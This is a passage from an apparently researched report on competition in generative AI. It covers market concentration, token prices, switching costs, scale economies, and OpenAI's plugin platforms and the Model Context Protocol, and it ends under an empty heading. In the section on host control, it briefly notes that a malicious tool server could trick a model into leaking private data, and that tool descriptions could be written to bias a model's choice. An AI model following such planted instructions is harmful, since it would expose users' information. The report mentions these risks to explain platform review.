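Partnerships also make concentration harder to measure. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that at the end of 2023 OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, had 30%. They contribute 2,421 points to the HHI if counted as two companies and 4,761 if counted as one. The difference is almost as large as the decline that Du reports over three years.

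All the sources show that OpenAI's share has fallen, including the survey by an OpenAI investor, whose respondents expected a further drop. This is strong evidence against the Windows mechanism, under which an early leader's share should have grown, but it does not rule out a new leader pulling ahead. According to Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning*, a later Menlo report put Anthropic's share of business spending at 40% in 2025, up from 12% in 2023, and OpenAI's at 27%. Those two shares alone contribute 2,329 points to the HHI, which suggests that concentration was rising again by Menlo's measure.

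### Prices

Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Du reports that a million input tokens cost $60 with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and $0.10 with Google's much better Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and about every 1.5 years for the middle class. The most expensive class showed no clear trend, partly because Du sorts models partly by price, so a top model that becomes cheap leaves its class.

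Falling prices do not prove that suppliers compete, since a monopolist whose costs fall sharply will usually cut prices too. Du attributes nearly all the decline to better software and model design. Prices for models that work through a problem step by step before answering are better evidence. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first full model of this kind, and DeepSeek entered in January 2025 with a similar model at $0.55. Du concludes that OpenAI's price had reflected market power rather than cost. OpenAI still charged $10 for its next such model, o3, that spring. But Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, note that GPT-5, which was more capable than o3, cost $1.25 in August. The leader could therefore charge a high price for a new ability only for months.

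Customers also do not simply choose the cheapest model. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API, and found almost no relationship between a model's cost and its usage. The study takes this as a sign that suppliers of expensive models have pricing power. Lock-in is an unlikely source of that power on OpenRouter, where a developer can switch models by changing a name in the request. Customers who pay more there probably think the model is better.

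### How many suppliers developers use

*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of surveyed organisations using generative AI used products based on several models, and 38% used four or more. About 47% used several cloud providers. The May 2025 survey covered 323 business leaders from a Harvard institute's mailing list, and only 0.5% of those contacted responded. Three of the four researchers work for the consultancy Charles River Associates and have advised technology companies on AI antitrust, including Microsoft on the investigations into its OpenAI partnership. Farronato joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the team had collected the data.

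Other surveys also suggest that companies use models from more than one provider. The Decoder reports that 78% of the companies in a16z's poll used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both.

But an organisation can use several models without being able to switch any of its products. If the lawyers use Claude and the sales team uses ChatGPT, the company counts as multi-homing even if neither team could easily change. OpenRouter data gives more direct evidence of what developers do with a single product. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that older models lose share inside each application that uses them. Existing applications are moving to newer models, rather than being replaced by new applications.

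OpenRouter attracts developers who want the option to switch, and its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts. The study predicts that companies that have tested and approved a particular setup will switch more slowly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which examined requests to models that anyone may download and host, found customers using old and new versions side by side. That is consistent with past integration slowing replacement, but a snapshot cannot show whether those customers kept the old versions because switching was hard or because they were satisfied with them.

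### Why porting is cheap

A program that uses a language model mostly makes one kind of call, sending text and settings and getting text back, whereas a Windows program makes many different calls to the operating system. OpenAI's format for these requests became common, and competitors copied it. DeepSeek's API accepts it, and Google offers a compatible option for Gemini. In the simplest case, a developer can switch providers by changing the web address, the access key and the model's name.

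American copyright law makes copying another company's programming interface fairly safe. When Google built Android, it copied about 11,500 lines of declarations from Sun Microsystems' Java so that programmers who knew Java could write phone apps with familiar commands. Google wrote its own code to carry out those commands. Oracle bought Sun in 2010 and sued Google the same year. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled six to two that the copying was fair use, partly because it let programmers apply their skills to a new product. The Court assumed, without deciding, that copyright protects such declarations, and excused Google's copying, so a court could in principle rule against another company that did the same. In Europe, the Court of Justice held in 2012 that copyright does not protect what a program does.

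A model API has a far smaller format than the Java API, and the supplier publishes it. Microsoft's competitors got usable descriptions of its server protocols only after several years and action by two governments, but a company that wants to accept OpenAI-style requests can read the documentation in an afternoon.

Intermediaries further reduce the work of switching models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) describes a move towards routing software such as LiteLLM, which sits between a company's programs and the models and can send each request to a different supplier. Makers of coding agents, which write and edit software for programmers, also help customers leave their rivals. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven such systems, OpenAI's Codex can import a user's past sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code and offers to translate the settings.

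### What makes leaving expensive

Two AI models can accept the same request and give different answers. Developers can look up what a Windows API call does in its documentation, but they have to try a model to learn how it behaves. Teams adjust their prompts until one model responds well, and write tests for the mistakes it tends to make. When they switch models, they have to repeat much of this work.

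Developers need to do some retesting when they switch hosts, even if the model stays the same. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared companies that host identical open models and found large differences in quality, speed and availability. One host performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly on problems that took several steps. Higher-priced hosts were consistently faster but not reliably better.

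Other costs depend on what the customer has built or signed:

- **Fine-tuning.** A customer can pay a supplier to train a model further on the customer's own examples. The customer keeps the examples, but usually cannot take the resulting model elsewhere.
- **Stored information.** Agents accumulate memories, and suppliers host indexes of customers' documents. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such services can make leaving more expensive even while token prices fall.
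- **Connections and permissions.** *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists links to other software, credentials and access rules among the things a customer must set up again.
- **Contracts.** Discounts for committed spending, prepaid credits and multi-year terms can make leaving uneconomic even where the technical work is trivial.

Whether a company switches depends on how these costs compare with the savings. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model and a rival offers equally good results for 10% less. Switching would save $100,000 a year. If the company only has to retest its products, at a cost of $40,000, it recovers the money in about five months. If it also has to rebuild workflows, bringing the total cost to $300,000, it needs three years. Few companies would accept that, because the rival's price advantage could disappear long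 before then.

In general, the time to recover the cost equals the cost of switching divided by the yearly saving. The size of the customer therefore matters a great deal if switching costs stay the same:

| Yearly spending on the model | Time to recover $40,000 | Time to recover $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 4 years | 30 years |
| $1 million | 5 months | 3 years |
| $10 million | 2 weeks | 4 months |

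The same figures show how much extra a supplier could charge. A customer that spends $1 million and wants to recover the cost of switching within a year will accept a price up to 4% above the rival's if it only has to retest, but up to 30% above if it has to rebuild. Large customers can get a better price by threatening to leave, but small ones benefit from those threats only if the supplier charges everyone the same, so published prices matter.

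Frequent releases weaken the lock-in because suppliers retire old models, so even a customer that stays has to test the replacement. If testing its current supplier's new version costs $25,000, testing the rival's instead costs only $15,000 more, which the company recovers in under two months. A customer can also keep a second supplier ready. Testing one for $40,000 a year is worthwhile for any company that spends more than $400,000 a year on models and can use the alternative to win a 10% discount.

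Some developers do switch models. The AI start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Savings that large would quickly cover even an expensive rebuild, so the case is weak evidence about smaller customers.

The most important difference from Windows is that a customer in any row of the table can switch without waiting for others to do the same. A PC buyer who moved to OS/2 lost access to most software until many others moved too. A company that changes model suppliers still bears switching costs, but a rival can win customers one by one. These costs can make individual customers pay more, but they do not make a small lead grow by itself.

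### Scale economies in computing, data and talent

Korinek, an economist, and Vipra, an AI policy researcher, explain that the large fixed cost of training a model could concentrate the market even if every developer can switch models freely. They cite an estimate that the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023, and another that spending on computing for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, the computing for a leading model in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion.

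The number of suppliers the market can support depends on whether it grows as fast as the cost of training a competitive model. Suppose training costs each supplier $4 billion a year and customers pay $20 billion a year more than it costs to run the models. The market can support five suppliers. If the training cost triples to $12 billion while the margin only doubles to $40 billion, it can support three. If both triple, it can still support five. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether the training cost or the market would grow faster.

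Data and talent reinforce the effect. Google and Meta can train on data from their own services, while many publishers have blocked AI companies from collecting theirs. One study found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's web crawler. Experienced researchers want to work where there are enough computing power and other good researchers, so entrants have to pay a premium to attract them.

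Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition in 2024. By users' ratings, the best model would have beaten the fifth best in only 57% of direct comparisons, and observers thought prices barely covered running costs. But Korinek and Vipra compared this with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies made losses until a shake-out left one or a few. They also identified some early exits. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the model developer Inflection in March 2024 and paid $650 million for a licence, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

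Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, both hold positions connected with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They reply that matching a leading model soon becomes cheap, citing an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $35 million a year later and $12 million after two years. They point to DeepSeek's V3, which outperformed the original GPT-4 and cost about $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. The $5 million excludes the cost of the research that made the cheap training possible, but anyone who follows the published method can avoid much of that cost.

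They also argue that training costs are small compared with the market. At the time, OpenAI had about $13 billion in yearly revenue and perhaps $5 billion in running costs, and a speculative estimate put the cost of training GPT-5 at $1 billion. That comparison leaves out failed experiments and most research. It also assumes that training costs will stop growing faster than revenue, which is the point in dispute.

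The two accounts partly describe different products. A few companies can afford to build the best model, while many can offer one as good as last year's best. Fast followers therefore protect a customer who needs routine summaries much better than one who needs the most capable coding agent. Goldstein and Salib themselves say a little market power may be useful because the profits pay for innovation, so they do not expect frontier prices to fall all the way to cost.

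### Cloud partnerships

High fixed costs also explain why AI labs depend on cloud companies. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider through its investment, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position against OpenAI once it had competing models of its own. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to use Amazon as its primary cloud provider.

Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, sees these deals mainly as a division of labour between companies with money and computing power and companies with expertise. Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, names no funder in the article's author note. He points out that Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in early 2025 and gave up its right of first refusal that October, while OpenAI signed contracts with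 Oracle and CoreWeave. He counts 648 investments in AI firms by thirteen large technology companies from July 2019 to the end of 2025, mostly in applications and tools, where a single winner is less likely.

Barnett argues persuasively that Microsoft did not lock in OpenAI. But the loosening of exclusivity does not show that the deals were harmless from the start, and some of it happened while competition authorities were investigating. The number of investments is also a poor measure of control, since one large deal with a leading lab may matter more than many small ones.

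A market with several models can still depend on very few cloud and chip suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that competing models may run on the same cloud or chips. A company that splits its work between two models on one cloud is protected if a lab raises its price, but not if the cloud company does. Asoni and colleagues counted about 85 companies developing foundation models, 30 selling AI computing, 20 designing chips and 5 making them. They view partnerships more favourably than Korinek and Vipra do, arguing that a lab that gets computing at cost can train larger models than one that raises the same money and pays market rates.

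### The commodity argument

In *Up the Stack* (2026), Narayanan and Kapur instead expect selling access to a model to become a low-margin business, like running an airline. Their reasoning rests on the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics. If two companies each spend $1 per unit to supply the same product and one charges $1.50, the other can take every customer by charging $1.49. They undercut each other until both charge $1, and neither earns anything towards its fixed costs.

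They argue that AI models meet the conditions for price competition unusually well. The leading models perform similarly, and public benchmarks make this easy to see. The labs have similar costs, any of them can serve customers anywhere, and routing tools make it easy to switch suppliers. They illustrate the difficulty of recovering investment with forecasts that companies will invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a 5% net margin, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's economic output.

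This argument is compatible with Korinek and Vipra's. Companies that sell at running cost cannot pay for training, so some will leave until the survivors can charge more. Narayanan and Kapur disagree with Korinek and Vipra about whether training costs will stay high. Narayanan and Kapur think the race to train ever larger models will slow, and that competition from slightly weaker models will keep prices low even if few companies remain at the frontier. Korinek and Vipra cite forecasts that the growth in training would continue for at least another three to five years.

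Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to seek profits from products built on their models. A lab that sells an assistant or an agent, rather than access to a model, can accumulate a customer's documents, instructions and habits. In their view, a "digital worker" that has spent years with every team in a company would be nearly impossible to dismiss. If they are right, lock-in would appear in products that businesses use every day, while the API market still looked competitive. Narayanan and Kapur find little sign so far of the network effect that helped Windows, in which apps attract users and users attract apps, even in the app stores that labs have tried to build around their assistants.

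### A model of openness and lock-in

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a supplier might deliberately create lock-in. In its two-period model, an incumbent sells a foundation model to a company that adapts it for users. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and how open to be. Openness here means anything that makes adaptation easier, from documentation to downloadable weights. In the second period, a rival offers its own foundation model at the low fee.

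Using the incumbent's model teaches the customer how to adapt it, which makes staying cheaper. Openness encourages use, but it also publishes knowledge that makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The customer stays if

k × Q ≥ η

where Q is how much it used the incumbent's model in the first period, k is how much each unit of use teaches it, and η is the incumbent's openness. The strategy that earns the incumbent most depends on k. With the values from one of Xu and colleagues' own illustrations, in which the two fees are 2.5 and 0.5 and full openness is 1.5, the results are:

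| Strength of learning (k) | First-period fee | Openness | Does the customer stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 0.26 | 0.5 | 1.41 | Yes |

When learning is weak, the incumbent charges a high fee and lets the customer leave. When learning is stronger, the incumbent restricts openness to make the rival harder to adopt. When it is stronger still, the incumbent can offer both low prices and openness because heavy use will keep the customer anyway. A supplier's low prices and good documentation may therefore indicate strong lock-in.

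In the last case, a rule requiring full openness can reduce the combined total of company profits and user benefit. The incumbent can no longer keep the customer, so it stops charging a low fee to win long-term business. In the example with k at 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5, first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1, and second-period use rises slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1. The rule lowers the combined total in this example but raises it when k is 0.25, so the harm depends on a fairly narrow range of conditions.

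The model leaves out factors that would weaken this result. Its customer considers only the current period and never asks for protection against lock-in, whereas the businesses that Asoni and colleagues surveyed seem to hedge deliberately. If what the customer learns also works with the rival's model, the incumbent has a harder time keeping the customer, and Xu and colleagues show that the harm from the openness rule can disappear. Nobody has measured k, but Xu and colleagues suggest comparing teams with different amounts of experience on the same adaptation task to see whether the skills transfer.

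### What each account predicts

| Account | What developers do | What happens to suppliers and prices |
|---|---|---|
| Windows mechanism | Abandon smaller suppliers | The early leader's share keeps growing |
| Scale economies (Korinek and Vipra) | Switch fairly easily, but among fewer suppliers | Labs drop out as training costs rise, and the survivors charge more |
| Commodity market (Narayanan and Kapur) | Switch models easily, but become tied to assistants and agents | API prices approach running costs, and profits move to products built on models |
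| Continued competition (Barnett; Asoni and colleagues) | Use several suppliers | Entry continues and no lasting leader emerges |
| Learning-based lock-in (Xu and colleagues) | Stay with a supplier whose model they have learned to adapt | Low early prices where learning is strong, high prices where it is weak |

This evidence counts against the Windows mechanism. OpenAI led early but lost share, and developers who can use several models generally do. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, may be an exception. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models, and each one gives other developers a reason to start with Qwen. But other companies can host Qwen too, so Alibaba has far less control over the resulting network than Microsoft had over Windows.

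Open models may not protect the market as well as Barnett argues, because an open product can displace one leader and create another if its owner keeps control of something essential alongside it. His example is Android, an open system that quickly displaced closed ones such as Nokia's. But Android's own market then tipped, and Google came to control the apps and services that phone makers needed.

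The evidence does not yet distinguish the scale-economies account from the commodity account, because both predict low prices while many labs are competing. The best test will come when a leading lab leaves the market. If the remaining labs raise API prices and keep them high, the scale-economies account is right. If prices stay near running costs while the labs earn more from assistants and agents, Narayanan and Kapur are right. A steady flow of labs like xAI, which reached the top three in users' ratings within 17 months of its founding, would support the sceptics.

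These accounts imply different remedies. Korinek and Vipra recommend common API standards, but suppliers have largely adopted one already, so an order like the one covering Microsoft's server protocols would add little. A portability rule could do more if it covered what customers store with a supplier, such as an agent's memories, saved instructions and document indexes. Regulators could also limit long commitments and exclusive terms, which are easier to detect and change than technical dependence.

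None of that would help a lab that cannot afford to train a competitive model. For that problem, Korinek and Vipra suggest sharing data and research results, reviewing mergers and partnerships more closely, and investing public money in research. They also propose barring labs from favouring their own products over those of customers who depend on their models. They add that safety may limit some of these measures, since openly releasing a highly capable model helps both competitors and anyone who wants to misuse it.

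## App stores inside chatbots and the Model Context Protocol

Developers gain little when others choose the same model API, but an assistant that runs other companies' apps could have the network effect that Windows had. OpenAI has tried to build such a platform three times since 2023. Meanwhile, the Model Context Protocol, a standard from its rival Anthropic, has made it easy to offer the same tools in every assistant.

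### Plugins, GPTs and apps

In March 2023 OpenAI announced its first plugins, which let ChatGPT call other companies' services, for instance to look for a flight or a restaurant table. By November OpenAI was moving to GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that anyone could customise by writing instructions and uploading files. Some plugin developers objected, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins* quotes one who thought plugins "superior to Custom GPTs". OpenAI switched plugins off in April 2024.

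When the GPT Store opened in January 2024, users had already made millions of GPTs, according to Coinspeaker's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store for Custom Chatbots*, and OpenAI promised to share revenue with their builders. Nearly two years later, VentureBeat's *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third party devs* (2025) reported few updates about the store and little news of builders earning much. A GPT was mostly a set of instructions, so a successful one was easy to imitate. OpenAI is now closing the whole system, and its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard date for large organisations. The closure will eventually cover every kind of account.

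OpenAI's third attempt, apps, began in October 2025 with Booking.com, Canva, Coursera, Expedia, Figma, Spotify and Zillow. An app can show a map, playlist or design that the user can work on inside the conversation. European users had to wait, according to The Decoder's *Developers can now build and deploy both apps and agents*. In December OpenAI opened a directory and invited submissions from any developer who could prove their identity. VentureBeat listed dozens of apps available by then.

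In 2026 OpenAI folded apps into a new product called plugins, which uses different technology from its 2023 plugins. A new plugin can contain a connection to an outside service, written instructions for the model (called skills), or both. It works in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In September OpenAI added plugin extensions. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026), these give a developer an entry in ChatGPT's sidebar, a panel where people work while they chat, or a viewer for the developer's own file type. Adobe is among the companies that will offer software this way (CNA, *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI*, 2026).

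| Platform | Opened | What developers could earn | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plugins | March 2023 | Nothing directly | Closed in April 2024 |
| GPT Store | January 2024 | A promised share of revenue | Closing |
| Apps, now part of the new plugins | October 2025 | Sales of physical goods | Open and growing |

OpenAI (2025) reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported 900 million in June 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion that September. These figures cover all of ChatGPT, so they do not show how many people use its apps. OpenAI (2025) also reported 4 million developers, but that count includes everyone who had built anything with its tools.

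ChatGPT's audience grew by half in a year when OpenAI was preparing to discard what people had built for the GPT Store. Microsoft could not have discarded Windows programs and grown in the same way. ChatGPT's early growth therefore probably owed little to outside apps. If an indirect network effect develops, OpenAI will already have a lead that it won in other ways.

The frequent changes may also make developers cautious. In October 2025 OpenAI launched Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents. Eight months later it told developers that the tool would close, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the date as 30 November 2026. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a network grows partly because people expect it to, so a company that closes its platforms every two years weakens that expectation.

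### What developers get in return

OpenAI has been slow to let developers charge for apps. In October 2025, it promised details about payments "soon" in *Introducing apps in ChatGPT*. That December, it said in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* that it was exploring digital goods. In July 2026, its help page *Build with the Apps SDK* still said details would come later.

Under OpenAI's current *Plugin guidelines*, a plugin may sell physical goods, normally by sending the buyer to the seller's own website, but it may not sell subscriptions, digital content or credits. Customers can sign in to an account they already pay for, but the plugin may not show them subscription plans or link to a page where they can upgrade. Plugins may not carry advertisements, although OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT itself.

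A language-learning company could therefore let its subscribers practise inside ChatGPT, but not sign up new ones there. On an iPhone it could do both, and would pay Apple a commission. ChatGPT therefore suits companies that already have customers elsewhere, such as Spotify or Adobe, much better than a start-up hoping to get its customers from ChatGPT. Because such companies also offer their products elsewhere, few of the important apps are exclusive to ChatGPT, so N, the value of exclusive apps in the first section's worked example, would be small.

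OpenAI forbids plugins from adding fees or surcharges for people who buy through ChatGPT, though sellers may run temporary discounts elsewhere. The rule does little harm at present because sellers usually take payment on their own sites, so OpenAI has no payment from which to deduct a commission. It could matter more if OpenAI began to charge sellers. Suppose OpenAI charged 5% and a rival assistant charged 2%. On a $100 purchase, a seller could not add the $3 difference to the ChatGPT price. It would have to absorb the cost or raise its price everywhere, in which case people who used the rival would help to pay ChatGPT's fee. Either way, the rival would gain little by charging less.

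Developers also have to worry that OpenAI will build a competing version of their product. According to Gizmodo, a 2023 update let ChatGPT analyse PDF files, which had been the whole business of many small companies. OpenAI's current guidelines ask plugins to offer something that ChatGPT's built-in features do not. If OpenAI adds a feature that a plugin already provides, it therefore gains both a competing product and a reason to refuse the plugin.

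The list of built-in features is growing. In October 2026 OpenAI announced in its release notes, *Napomene o izdanju*, a wider launch of its personal finance tool and a way to try on clothes in a photograph. According to Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026), OpenAI's new document, spreadsheet and slide editors are meant to replace Google Docs, Microsoft Word and Notion. Miller's *There's an AI app store waiting to happen* (2026) compares Anthropic and OpenAI to Apple in 2007, when Apple expected to write all the iPhone's software itself. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced its plugin extensions eleven days earlier, but it fits the company's habit of adding the most popular functions directly to ChatGPT.

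### How the Model Context Protocol works

ChatGPT's apps run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024. The application a person uses, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is the host. The host runs a separate client to manage its connection to each outside service. The company that owns the service runs a server, a program that answers the client's requests.

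OpenAI's instructions for developers use an imaginary notes service as an example. If someone asks an assistant to summarise the decisions in their notes about a product launch, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. **Connection.** The client contacts the notes company's server. The two programs establish which version of the protocol and which features they both support, and the user signs in to the notes account if necessary.
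2. **Tool listing.** The client asks what the server can do. The server returns a list of tools, here one for searching notes and one for reading a note. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs that the tool accepts.
3. **Choice.** The host gives these descriptions to the model together with the user's question. The model picks the search tool and writes the input, "launch".
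4. **Tool call.** The host checks whether it needs the user's permission. The client then sends the server the name of the tool and the input.
5. **Result.** The server searches its own database and returns the matching notes. The host passes them to the model, which may call the second tool to read one of them before it writes its answer.

Every request from the model to the notes company goes through the host. Even though the protocol is open, the company that runs the host can therefore decide which servers to connect, which tools to show the model and when to ask the user.

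The model also chooses between tools by reading their descriptions, so a developer could cheat by writing that its tool is always the best one to use. OpenAI bans descriptions that criticise other plugins or try to make the model favour one plugin over others, much as search engines penalise websites for stuffing pages with keywords.

### From 1,000 connectors to 205

Without a common standard, connecting five assistants to 200 tools would take 1,000 connectors, one for each pair. With MCP, each assistant needs one client implementation and each tool needs one server, for a total of 205. Adding a sixth assistant would take 200 new connectors without MCP and one new client implementation with it.

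MCP helps small assistants most. In the worked example, a small platform lost its apps because developers could not recover the cost of supporting it. But a developer who has built an MCP server for ChatGPT can offer the same server to Claude at little extra cost, even if Claude brings far fewer customers.

The saving is smaller in practice because companies also have to apply to each assistant's directory. If all 200 tools apply to all five, there are 1,000 applications. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* asks developers who connect a server for five examples of requests that should work, three that should not, a video and, if the service needs a login, a test account with sample data. If a connector or server costs $20,000 to build and an application costs $2,000, building a separate connector for each pairing of tool and assistant would cost $20 million. The shared protocol would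 cost $4.1 million to implement and another $2 million in applications, so the total would fall by about 70%, and applications would make up a third of the remaining cost.

A standard connection does not make tools work equally well with every assistant. A tool description that works with one model may fail with another, so a careful developer still tests the tool in each assistant, much as companies retest their products when they change model APIs.

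### Who adopted MCP and who runs it

Anthropic had far fewer consumers than OpenAI, so it had a small company's usual reasons to want a common standard. OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025 and Google followed in April, which is a little surprising because Katz and Shapiro found that companies with large networks tend to resist compatibility. But in early 2025 no company had a large collection of exclusive tools to protect, and supporting MCP gave OpenAI access to servers that developers had already written for Claude and other programs.

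In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the new body with Anthropic, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon supported it. MCP's maintainers kept control of technical decisions. Anthropic can therefore no longer change MCP's terms to suit itself, and anyone may use the published version without asking permission.

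Anthropic and OpenAI worked with other developers on MCP Apps, an extension of the protocol that lets a server supply buttons, forms and maps along with its answers. Claude began showing interactive apps in January 2026, and OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* lists compatibility with MCP Apps from February. Claude's directory of connectors contains many of the same services as ChatGPT's, including Canva and Figma, so a user who prefers Claude gives up few outside tools.

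Google has relied more on its own services. Gemini can search a user's Gmail, Drive and Calendar, so Google had little need to recruit partners for the tools people use most at work. Google will begin to close Gems, its equivalent of custom GPTs, in March 2027, according to Comms With AI's guide *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, which recommends replacing both with skills. Skills are easier to move than GPTs were because a skill is essentially a folder of written instructions and files, and Anthropic published its format as an open standard.

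Even OpenAI's plugin packages are becoming portable. Agent Plugins, one of the two formats OpenAI accepts, keeps OpenAI-specific settings in a separate section, so another company's assistant could in principle read the rest.

### The control that remains with the host

An open protocol standardises how assistants connect to tools, but each company still chooses which tools its assistant offers. OpenAI reviews every plugin before listing it in the public directory, then scans the developer's server daily. Users cannot see a newly added tool until it passes the checks. If a developer changes an existing tool, ChatGPT may keep using the old description while OpenAI reviews the change. OpenAI also handles developers' appeals.

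This is reasonable because a server could change after approval, and a malicious one could try to trick the model into sending it private information. Since June 2026, users have also been able to choose whether a connected app must ask permission every time, before making any change, or only before important changes. These choices protect users, but they also affect competition if an outside app has to interrupt users for permission and OpenAI's own equivalent does not.

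Ranking may matter more than approval. OpenAI gives better placement, including suggestions during ChatGPT conversations, to plugins with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction", and it measures both. People can scroll past the featured apps in a phone's app store, but someone who asks ChatGPT for a hotel may see a single suggestion and accept it. 杨 reported in September that OpenAI was changing how it ranks and recommends plugins, and that users would still choose which ones to use.

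Two further rules would make it hard for a plugin to become a platform. OpenAI says it cannot approve plugins that mainly act as unofficial connectors to other companies' services, including software that simply passes requests along. It also bars plugins from telling the model to use another plugin. A plugin that gave access to hundreds of other tools, in any assistant, would threaten ChatGPT's directory as Netscape's browser threatened Windows, and these rules give OpenAI grounds to reject it. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for the rules, since it cannot easily check tools hidden behind an intermediary, but they would still hinder such a plugin.

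OpenAI tells developers that individuals and companies can also connect ChatGPT to their own server without listing it in the public directory. This is similar to installing a Windows program from a company's website. It suits a business with an IT department, but few consumers would go to the trouble, so a developer with a consumer product still needs the listing.

The companies also control which outside programs can use their subscriptions. At its September conference, OpenAI let people with a paid ChatGPT plan use their allowance in about 15 partner apps, according to Shipper. Anthropic, by contrast, started blocking outside coding tools in January 2026 if they ran on Claude consumer subscriptions instead of the more expensive API.

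OpenAI's approach is more welcoming to developers, but it could produce a stronger network effect than the app directory does. A partner normally pays for the model each time a customer uses its app. If customers bring their own ChatGPT allowance, the partner saves that money, and saves more as more people subscribe. Each partner that accepts the subscription also makes it more valuable. A partner that switched to Claude would have to start paying for its customers' use again. An app could accept several subscriptions, as a shop accepts several credit cards, but only if the other labs allow it.

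### How many assistants people use

Consumers often try several assistants but mostly settle on one. The Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots. Of all those surveyed, 59% had used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini, 20% Meta AI, 14% Microsoft's Copilot, 9% Character.ai and 3% Claude. These shares add up to 128%, so teenagers who used chatbots had used two of the six on average.

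Weekly use looks much more concentrated. The venture firm a16z reported at the end of 2025 that fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users had visited another large company's assistant. Only 9% of consumers paid for more than one of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the coding tool Cursor. The two surveys are compatible if people try a second assistant, or come across one in WhatsApp or Windows, and then go back to the first. The weekly figure matters more for competition, because an assistant that someone has only tried once isn't used regularly enough to learn that person's habits.

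By contrast, most of the businesses that Asoni and colleagues surveyed used several models. Employees may also use one assistant at work and another at home, which keeps them familiar with both.

If apps were exclusive, it would be dangerous for most consumers to use only one assistant, because developers would build for the assistant with the most users. MCP lets developers serve every assistant cheaply, but each assistant's owner still controls access to the consumers who use no other. A hotel that wants to reach someone who uses only ChatGPT has to go through ChatGPT, even if it also supports other assistants. Armstrong described this as a competitive bottleneck. Several assistants can stay in business while each charges sellers heavily for access to its own users.

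### Memory and habit

Switching costs are the other reason people stay. ChatGPT has stored facts about its users since 2024, and since April 2025 it has also been able to draw on all their past conversations. A person who has told one assistant about their job, health and family would have to repeat it all to a new one, and until then the new assistant would seem worse even if its model were better.

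Agents that work continuously make switching even harder. At the September conference OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that keep their own long-running memory and can act while the user's computer is off. Shipper gave his agent access to his email and Slack, and it warned him that a new flight would clash with a meeting request he had not read. He found it too buggy to recommend, but noticed that he had begun to use it out of habit. He told people who already relied on a competitor's agent that switching was probably not worthwhile unless they used ChatGPT or Codex heavily. This is one reviewer's experience over a few days, but it shows how soon such a product could become hard to leave, as Narayanan and Kapur predicted.

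Most consumers pay nothing for their assistant, so a rival cannot offset their switching costs with a discount, as new entrants in other markets usually can. It has to offer an assistant enough better that people will put up with the trouble of moving, or bundle its assistant with something they already have.

ChatGPT's memory is a switching cost rather than a network effect, because what it stores about one person does not directly help other users. Memory would contribute to a data feedback loop only if OpenAI used the conversations to improve its models for everyone. OpenAI can do this with conversations from consumer accounts unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on data from business plans.

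### What users can take with them

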